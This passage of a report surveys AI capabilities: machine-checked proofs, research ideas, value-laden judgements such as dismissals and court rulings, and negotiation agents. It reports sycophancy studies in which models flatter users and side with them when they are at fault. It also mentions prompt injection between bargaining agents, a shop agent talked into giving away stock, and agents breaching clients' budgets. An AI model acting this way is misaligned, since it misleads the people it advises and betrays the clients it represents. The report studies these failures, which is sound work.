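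Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, contributed the overall direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a version of the real problem that resembled that setting. By his account, Claude then far outpaced him. Other people contributed less directly, through earlier work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

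So the proof was a joint achievement, and it doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone. But Alpöge could not have supplied all the insight, since he released the proof before he had mastered large parts of its mathematics. Human insight is an even less likely explanation for the other cases. Most of the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to the Quanta report that Torres summarises. People chose the problems and built the systems, but they didn't guide the model step by step.

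Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
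- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, which rules out an altered definition that makes the theorem trivial.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The hypothesis is therefore true, even if no one can yet explain why.

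### What the proofs leave open

People had asked all three questions long before AI answered them. Choosing a question can require as much insight as answering it, and the three proofs are little evidence that AI has the insight to choose. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether AI could "solve" mathematics as many people say it solved chess. A chess program has a fixed aim, but mathematicians also decide which questions and definitions are worth having. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that making these decisions depends on understanding, because people who lack it can't work out what they need to know next.

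AI has sometimes found important results that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's earlier August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that lie on the critical line.

A by-product of an AI's proof can also go unnoticed. To prove the 9/4 result, OpenAI's model first showed that checking whether all items in a list are different requires a circuit that grows faster than the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the first bound of its kind, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) then supplied a computer-checked link between the networks in OpenAI's proof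 and ordinary circuits.

This suggests that a model can produce a major result without recognizing its importance. But OpenAI's staff missed it too, and they may never have asked the model which parts of its proof mattered most.

It is also unclear whether AI has created a new framework. One candidate is OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper almost unreadable and wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The code might be useful only in this proof, or it might become the basis of a new field. To find out, mathematicians would have to understand it well enough to try it on other problems.

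That can happen quickly. Human experts had already worked through an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared in October. The full proof will probably take longer. The written versions that Alpöge considered ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide, but it is unfinished and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

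AI has not yet shown that it can create a new framework and recognise that others should adopt it. That could soon change. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

The claim also gives researchers little reason to think their jobs are safe. Few ever change the framework of their field, and most spend their careers combining known ideas and exploring what follows from them. AI can now do that kind of work in mathematics at the highest level. A mathematician whose job is to prove other people's conjectures could lose that job even though AI has not yet produced a new geometry.

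### Research ideas without a proof checker

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. A sociologist with a new idea has to collect data, and may not know for years whether it is any good. Researchers can still compare AI's ideas with people's by asking experts to judge both without telling them which are which.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared AI and expert ideas for research on language models in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas, review them or both. An AI system wrote proposals on the same topics, and the experimenters put all the proposals into a common style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their origin. Reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts' and perhaps slightly less feasible.

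This was a striking result for a 2024 model, but it had two weaknesses. The system repeated itself so much that only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct. Reviewers agreed only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, when guessing would give 50%, so a high rating was weak evidence that an idea would work.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either an expert or the AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas scored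 higher.

Suppose, for example, that an AI proposes that a model will make fewer factual errors if it first argues with itself in two languages. The idea sounds original. After 100 hours of work, a researcher finds that the model makes the same mistakes in both languages and that simply asking it to check its answer works better. An experienced researcher might have suspected this from the start, because they had seen similar schemes fail.

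These studies tested a model that is more than two years old, in one branch of computer science, so they can't show how good today's models' ideas are. They do show that testing AI's ideas requires carrying them out. When Kirgis and colleagues let newer agents run their own projects, the agents proposed impressive directions but dropped the most ambitious within a day. This shows a similar gap between promising ideas and finished results, though poor execution may be as much to blame as poor ideas.

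More recent trials are encouraging but informal. To test whether Fable 5.2 could do original academic work, Mollick asked it to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research. Unlike in the mathematical proofs, the AI had to choose the problem itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the resulting research "actually interesting and useful". This is a favourable opinion of a single project, with no human paper for comparison. It is some evidence that AI can produce worthwhile new ideas even where a computer cannot check them, but much weaker evidence than a blind study would be.

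### Could an AI from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test, which The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

The test is well chosen because physicists already had many of the ingredients. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and had realised by 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. But nobody had the idea that mass curves space and time, and that planets follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. Newton's theory treats gravity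 as a force acting across a fixed space, so the new idea changed the framework as well as the formula.

A system that passed would refute the claim that AI cannot create a new framework, provided its training data included no later physics. The idea would only need to be new to the system. But success could depend on how much help the system got. Asking it to "explain gravity as the curvature of space and time" would reveal the main idea, and even asking it to reconcile gravity with special relativity would give it Einstein's question.

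The testers also know the right answer, which is a problem if they choose among the system's theories. If the system proposed 1,000 theories and a physicist picked the one that matched Einstein's, the physicist would have recognised the right theory, not the system. A fairer test would require the system to choose one theory and defend it before anyone graded it. It could do this partly by calculating Mercury's orbit, since a theory that produced the missing 43 arcseconds would have strong support. Passing the test would therefore not show how well AI can judge new frameworks in fields where there is no such number to match.

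A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, so the system might be less capable overall. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. Testers could learn more by also giving the system problems that physicists solved soon afterwards within existing theory. In 1912, for example, Peter Debye improved on Einstein's model of how solids store heat. If the system could match Debye's work but not general relativity, that would be better evidence that it struggles specifically with new frameworks.

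## Value-laden judgement: competence and authority

A manager who has to dismiss one of two good employees cannot check the decision against an observation, as an astronomer can check a theory of gravity against Mercury's orbit. Suppose a customer service team loses the budget for one post. Ruth has worked there for 19 years, trained half the team and would struggle to find another job. Sam joined two years ago and resolves far more cases a week. The manager knows all this and still has to decide how much weight to give Ruth's service relative to Sam's output.

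This decision is value-laden, meaning the right answer depends on how someone weighs competing values, so informed people can disagree about it. The dismissal also raises other kinds of questions.

| Question | Kind | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two will resolve more cases next year? | Factual uncertainty | Waiting and counting |
| Which of two farewell messages reads better? | Taste | Nothing has to, since the manager can just pick one |
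| How much severance pay would Ruth get? | Sensitive subject | Her contract and the payroll records |
| How much should 19 years of service count against higher output? | Value-laden judgement | Facts help, but not by themselves |

The manager doesn't have to justify preferring one farewell message to another, but does owe Ruth or Sam a reason for the dismissal. A payroll program can calculate severance pay, even though it is a painful subject.

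A scoring sheet shows how the decision depends on values. The manager marks each employee out of ten for performance and for what the company owes them. Ruth gets 6 and 9, and Sam gets 9 and 2. If performance gets 80% of the weight and obligation gets the rest, the manager keeps Sam, by 7.6 to 6.6. If performance gets 60%, the manager keeps Ruth, by 7.2 to 6.2. The totals are equal at 70%. AI can do this arithmetic and may estimate the marks well, but someone still has to choose the weight.

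### Two reasons to leave the decision to a person

People may want a manager rather than AI to choose because they think AI judges worse than people do (the competence claim), or because they think certain decisions should be made by someone who can be held accountable, however good the AI's judgement is (the authority claim).

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". This is a claim about competence, which a better model could prove wrong. Judge Edith Jones of the US Fifth Circuit, quoted in Legal Tech Monitor's *In opinion footnote 5th Circuit calls out trial judges AI use* (2026), wrote that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Read literally, this is a claim about authority, and no improvement in AI would weaken it.

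The competence claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging well means noticing the considerations that matter in a case and giving each a reasonable weight.
2. AI does this worse than competent people.
3. So AI makes worse value-laden judgements.

The best objection is that the second premise needs a standard for judging AI wrong. If competent people disagree about how to weigh the considerations, they can't prove that AI is wrong just by pointing to their own verdicts.

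The authority claim runs differently:

1. Some decisions seriously harm a person on grounds that reasonable people could reject.
2. That person should be able to question whoever decides, challenge the decision and hold the decider responsible.
3. Nobody can hold an AI responsible in this way.
4. So a person should make these decisions, even if AI would weigh the case better.

The best objection to insisting on a human manager is that human decision-makers are often biased and, in practice, unaccountable, so having one may give Ruth no real protection.

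### When experts disagree about what is good

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office tasks, gives a broad measure of how often experts agree when they grade the same AI output against the same professional's work. Two matching verdicts count as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss as one half. The average agreement was 70.8%.

The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random between win, tie and loss would score about 56%. If there were no ties and every expert had the same chance of reaching the more common verdict, that chance would have to be about 82% to produce 70.8% agreement. Even a perfect predictor of the majority's view would then disagree with any one expert on almost a fifth of the comparisons. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7%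 of the time, only about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other.

The "correct" verdict on a single comparison therefore depends partly on who grades it. Values explain only some of the disagreement. Experts also considered style and format, and Justified Posteriors' *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value* treats the disagreement as a problem of taste. In other cases, one expert probably noticed a mistake that another missed. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As models improve, a single expert's verdict becomes a poorer guide to which work is better.

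Experts don't always agree with themselves either. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study of law exams in which AI grades sometimes matched a professor's almost as closely as the professor's own regrading did. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) reports that Nyarko and colleagues found that law professors preferred a language model's answers to students' contract law questions over other professors' answers. Explaining contract law rarely requires much weighing of values, however, so we can infer little from this about decisions such as whom a manager should dismiss.

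The objection to the competence claim is partly right, because disagreement between experts makes it hard to show that AI has chosen the wrong weights. But people who disagree about Ruth and Sam can still agree that some ways of deciding are bad. A manager shouldn't misread 19 years of service as 9, ignore one side of the case or change the weights to please whoever is asking. Researchers can test AI for these faults without first agreeing on the right answer.

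### Following the rule every time

Experiments with judges test whether AI ignores one side of a case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffered severe injuries in a car accident, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge only had to decide which state's law applied.

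Some versions of the case used a fixed rule from Wyoming, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others used a looser standard from South Dakota, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that state to be the one where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger seemed more sympathetic.

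GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on the model or the judges.

The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%, so their departures from the law were not entirely random. Some may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two-thirds of her compensation. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one answer, so some of the "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and some made plain mistakes, such as misreading where the passenger lived. The experiment shows that GPT-5 applies legal rules more reliably than judges working under those conditions, but not which of them reaches fairer results.

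In their earlier experiment, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same appeal against a war crimes conviction that 31 federal judges had considered. In one version, precedent supported the conviction, but the defendant had expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Law students behaved more like the model than like the judges. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, it often mentioned the defendant's regret and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

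Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this balance more directly. They compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice ignored the law.

This is good evidence for the competence claim because it concerns the ability to balance values at all, whatever the right balance is. Suppose Ruth and Sam's company has a policy of dismissing the most recent hire. An AI told to follow the policy would probably dismiss Sam, even if Sam had just turned down another job at the company's request. A good manager would at least ask whether the policy should apply.

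The evidence has limits. A model that follows the law when told to is also doing what it was asked. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would decide. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind today's best models. But GPT-5 was more rigid than GPT-4o in the accident case, so better models are not necessarily more flexible.

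AI may be more useful for noticing considerations than for weighing them. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents and people to list the risks of four products, including a chatbot that imitates a dead person. The agents found more risks to society as a whole than human experts did, but other experts judged the human experts' risks more likely to happen. Similarly, AI might remind the manager that only Ruth understands the old billing system, and leave the manager to decide how much that matters.

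### Telling the manager what the manager wants to hear

The judges' case files presented both sides, whereas a manager who asks a chatbot for advice usually presents only one and may already have a preference. AI models are prone to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, give the example of someone who asks how to approach a "difficult coworker". A sycophantic model accepts that the coworker is difficult and gives advice on that basis. Across eight models and about 3,000 personal questions, the models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. If the manager asks how to "let a difficult employee go", the model may help write Ruth's dismissal letter without asking what she did.

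*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), a larger study, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

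Cheng and colleagues then measured the effects on users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a franker one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, neither effect differed significantly between participants who believed the advice came from a person and those who believed it came from AI. Warning a manager that the adviser is a machine may therefore not help much.

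People nonetheless trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, they also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. Users' ratings are therefore poor evidence that AI gives good moral advice, and training models on such ratings could make them more sycophantic.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) objects that politeness and empathy often look the same as flattery, so researchers must decide where sycophancy begins before they can measure it. A reply that comforts an anxious manager may be kind rather than sycophantic, and Reddit readers are sometimes wrong about who is to blame.

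*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) uses a measure that largely avoids this problem. The researchers described each of 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both people that they were not at fault. The researchers chose conflicts in which readers had cleared one person and the other was at fault, to exclude cases where both were blameless.

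DeepSeek's model cleared both people in 43% of conflicts through its public app and in 82.3% through its API for software developers. But across the four models and several kinds of sycophancy, the public apps were generally worse. Since most studies use the API, they may underestimate how much sycophancy ordinary users encounter. The other three models were ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the problem persisted in models newer than those in the earlier studies, though later ones may do better.

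An adviser that recommends dismissing whichever of Ruth and Sam the manager likes less isn't weighing the case at all, which is a clearer failure of competence than rigidity is. The manager can check for this by describing the case in two separate conversations, favouring Ruth in one and Sam in the other. If the recommendation changes, it is worth little.

### Someone who has to answer for it

Even if a future model passes all these tests, the authority claim supports leaving the dismissal to the manager. Its defenders have three main arguments.

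The argument from accountability is that Ruth needs someone to confront. She can ask the manager for reasons, appeal to a more senior manager or take the company to court. A manager who acted in bad faith may lose their job, but an AI has no job or reputation to lose. Eric Posner, whose lecture appears in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, makes a similar point about courts, where judges work within a hierarchy and respond to political and social pressure. He wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" even when a case could go either way.

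The argument from consent is that people should have some say in who holds power over them. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine as a judge if they couldn't influence it through appointments. Ruth accepted a manager's authority when she took the job, but she never agreed to let a software company decide how much her service counts. This argument is weaker than the first, because employees rarely choose their managers, and employers could ask them to accept decisions by AI in future contracts. It gives employers a reason to get employees' consent before letting AI make decisions about them, but doesn't rule out such decisions permanently.

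The third argument is that Ruth has a right to an explanation. AI can easily write one, but Posner warns that the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the decision. If the AI cites her slow work, Ruth can't tell whether that was the actual reason or merely sounded plausible.

Human explanations have the same defect. The judges in the war crimes experiment were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A manager may likewise dismiss Ruth out of dislike and give her performance as the reason. People are also inconsistent with one another. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) examined 112,312 US civil cases, which courts assign to judges at random, and found that judges' personal tendencies help to predict the outcome.

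AI may even be easier to examine than a manager. Unlike with a manager, an investigator could run Ruth's case a thousand times, changing only her name or her years of service, and see what alters the result.

This reply seriously weakens the argument from explanation. But accountability requires that other people can question managers and impose consequences for dishonesty or bias, not that managers are free of either. Where no one can do this in practice, the reply is a good reason to give Ruth a proper appeal, which she would not get if AI replaced the manager.

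The company could still be legally responsible for an AI's decision and pay Ruth compensation if the decision was unlawful. For many small decisions, such as who works on a public holiday, that may be enough. For a dismissal, Ruth also has a claim to hear from someone who considered her case and will defend the result. A manager who approves the AI's choice without thinking can't do this, even if the approval satisfies a law that requires human oversight. But a manager can take a lot of advice from AI and still be answerable, as long as the manager makes the final choice and could explain it without referring to the AI.

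### One set of weights in thousands of offices

A popular model's views could affect millions of people, whereas an individual manager's odd views affect one team. An average accuracy score can hide how the model affects them. In the accident experiment, the older GPT-4.1 gave the expected legal answer 50% of the time, much like the judges' 52%, but it was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule. People in Wyoming would have had no chance of getting the right law from GPT-4.1, but at least some chance with human judges.

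The same can happen when no answer is clearly wrong. Suppose 10,000 managers face a choice identical to the one between Ruth and Sam. If 6,000 of them give performance more than 70% of the weight, 6,000 Ruths and 4,000 Sams lose their jobs. If all the managers use one model that sets the weight at 75%, all 10,000 Ruths lose theirs. An update that lowered the weight to 65% would reverse every decision, perhaps without anyone outside the software company knowing why. A Ruth who applied for work elsewhere could be judged by the same weights in that employer's hiring software.

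This uniformity has advantages. Employees in the same position get the same result whichever manager they have, and one correction can fix an error everywhere. Katz and Zamir found that models vary far less than people. They consider consistency generally a virtue but also discuss its drawbacks.

Using several models may not restore the variety. In the accident experiment, Gemini 3 Pro reached exactly the same outcomes as GPT-5. Models may differ more where the law leaves room for choice. If they do, an employer or court that picks a model also picks a set of values. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for a legal technology company, calls the choice of model "an exercise of legal judgment".

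Disagreement also helps people change rules they come to see as unjust. In 2019, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the damage cap used in the accident experiment, and courts in several other states have struck down similar caps. They ruled on legal grounds, so a strictly law-abiding AI might have reached the same result if a lawyer had made the right argument. But lawyers are more likely to bring such cases when they know some judges have doubts about the rule.

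A sycophantic model would instead leave the 10,000 managers' disagreements in place, because it would agree with each of them. Some of those managers would otherwise have asked a colleague, who might have told them they were being unfair to Ruth.

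## Negotiation: bargaining on someone's behalf

An AI that tends to agree with people may also give way to the other side when it bargains on someone's behalf. Negotiation is on the UK Government Office for Science's list of work that skilled people would still do better in 2030 if AI progress slowed. Companies already use AI for it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that people could not feasibly handle one by one. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that agents now close many such deals.

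### Dividing a fixed sum and enlarging it

Suppose a carpenter will sell a dining table for $800 or more, and a customer will pay up to $1,000. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement. If the customer's limit were $750, there would be no such zone, and a good negotiator would walk away.

If they discuss only the price, they are dividing a fixed $200, so every dollar one gains costs the other a dollar. But suppose these limits assume delivery in a month. Delivering this week would cost the carpenter $30 in overtime and be worth an extra $120 to the customer, who has guests coming.

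| Deal | Carpenter's gain | Customer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900, delivery in a month | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $980, delivery in a month | $180 | $20 | $200 |
| $975, delivery this week | $145 | $145 | $290 |

Both do better with the last deal than with an even split of the first $200. Negotiators call this log-rolling, where each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. To find the trade, someone has to learn that the customer is in a hurry. But a customer who admits this also reveals that they would pay more, so a negotiator has to share enough to find good trades without giving away their limit.

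An agent that bargains for a client has to compute good offers, work out the other side's limits, resist manipulation and keep to the client's interests. If the parties will meet again, it also has to maintain a good reputation. AI does some of these things better than others.

### Computing offers

The best current models are good at finding trades that benefit both sides. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each bargaining with a copy of itself. In one game, two agents traded two kinds of goods that they valued differently. When each agent knew which good the other preferred, but not by how much, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the largest possible total gain and Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1%. More complicated deals were harder. GPT-5.1 achieved 97.2% with two kinds of goods, but only 63.8% in a set of markets with ten.

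Models differ more in how hard they push on price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business and bought stock from suppliers. An agent that accepted every supplier's first quote would score 0.50 for negotiation. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596, and no model bargained prices down to the suppliers' costs.

Training can improve this kind of bargaining. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models as sellers. The largest, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.623, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra, neither of which had this training. A trained model with 4.5 billion parameters did about as well as Sonnet. When a simulation supplies both sides' limits, a computer can calculate the seller's profit instantly, so haggling over a price is a verifiable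 task. Poor haggling is therefore probably one of the easier weaknesses to fix, although a seller trained on simulated buyers may do worse with real ones.

An agent could also leave the calculations to other software. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with the two strongest of its purpose-built negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The largest had 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models.

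### Using what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use information about the other side to get a better deal. Pairs of agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery time and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but sellers who had it got worse deals than sellers who didn't, and their buyers got better ones. The sellers often gave buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. In the same position, the carpenter's agent might learn that the customer needs the table this week and offer early delivery for free. The final terms also depended more on the first price anyone proposed than on what the agents valued.

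Those agents used Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, open models from 2025. Some newer models have almost the opposite problem. When Erdogan and colleagues told GPT-6 Sol agents each other's exact values in the exchange game, the agents made more offers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain. In games that gave the second agent more scope to do this, its gain as a share of the possible total rose by 11.1 percentage points, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with the same information because it found better trades.

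A separate game about a single price shows how tough some of the newer models can be. Erdogan and colleagues scored each agreement for how evenly it divided the gains:

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

Here *v* is the buyer's limit, *c* is the seller's limit and *p* is the price. An even split scores 1. For the table with delivery in a month, $900 scores 1 and $980 scores 0.36.

When Grok 4.7 agents knew each other's limits and could exchange up to six messages, they always reached a deal, but their average score was 0.17, equivalent to selling the table for about $991 or $809. Sellers took 98.7% of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4% when they spoke second, so a client's result depended largely on which agent spoke first. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements averaged 0.92, equivalent to about $928 or $872.

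Demanding too much can also prevent a deal. In an auction game, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the participants' limits ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. If the carpenter knows the customer will pay up to $1,000, and the customer knows the carpenter will take as little as $800, the carpenter may ask for $980 while the customer offers $820, and they lose a deal that both wanted.

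### Bluffs, tricks and hidden instructions

An agent also has to know when to stand firm. In a case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and the leader of another group divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The score was the sum of both groups' points. Opus proposed a split worth 39 points, the other leader wanted one worth 37 and threatened to walk away, and Opus gave in. The other leader would have accepted the 39-point split if Opus had repeated it.

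Giving in may have been reasonable. If no deal would have scored zero and Opus had only one more chance, repeating its offer made sense only if the other side was more than about 95% (37/39) likely to accept. But an agent that always reasons this way is easy to exploit, because anyone who knows it does so can win a small concession with an empty threat.

Some agents challenge false claims. In experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal. In another negotiation, Gemini disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed, and then secured the best possible trade.

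People can be more inventive than a simulated opponent. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which the receiving agent treats text in a message as an instruction. Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt injection could work in bargaining between AI agents and that theories of human negotiation did not fully explain it. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market where researchers can study such manipulation from product search to payment.

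### Acting for the client

An agent can bargain skilfully and still make a deal its client doesn't want. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell real products, including electronics, cars and houses, in simulated negotiations. Some buyers' agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost.

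Buyers' agents also settled sooner when they had more to spend, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A customer who gives such an agent a $1,000 limit may therefore pay more for the same table than one who sets the limit at $900.

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still make some of these mistakes. In the single-price game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a deal worse than no deal in 8.9% of negotiations when it had no information about the other side's limit, and in none when it was given both limits.

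Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real clients and real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One received a snowboard identical to one they already owned, because the agent had judged their taste correctly but didn't know what they had.

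The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), suggests that its market fell short mainly because of such gaps in knowledge rather than poor bargaining. Employees talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and their agents then traded books. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. Given any two of those books, the agents agreed with their clients about which was better 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

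Clients may also differ in how hard they want an agent to push. One Project Deal participant asked for tough bargaining, while another didn't want coworkers to see them as a haggler. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Deals that leave a good impression

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, which all used GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations in total. Some were only about price, while others, such as those over a job offer, covered several terms.

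Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth reached more deals and left the other side with a better impression. In negotiations with several terms, they also earned more points overall, mainly because fewer of their negotiations broke down. When they reached a deal, however, they earned fewer points from it, while dominant agents claimed more.

A good impression matters more when the same parties deal again, but agents do not always benefit from experience. In E-Commerce Bench, 16 of the 18 models tended to pay more when they went back to the same honest supplier for the same item.

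*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gave agents methods for keeping track of whom to trust over repeated negotiations. In results for one model, agents using these methods identified the parties to distrust at least 93% of the time. Yet they reached agreement in 94% to 97% of negotiations, compared with 94.5% without the methods. The agreement rate had little room to rise, but the total gains barely rose either.

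### When one side has the better agent

Project Deal also included a secret experiment. Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three simulated copies with the same people and goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so using the weaker agent cost a client roughly 12% or 13% of that. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through an Opus agent and $38 through a Haiku agent.

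The clients didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people in the mixed markets who were represented once by each model, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Outside an experiment, they would have been even less likely to notice, because someone who sells a bike once has no second price to compare.

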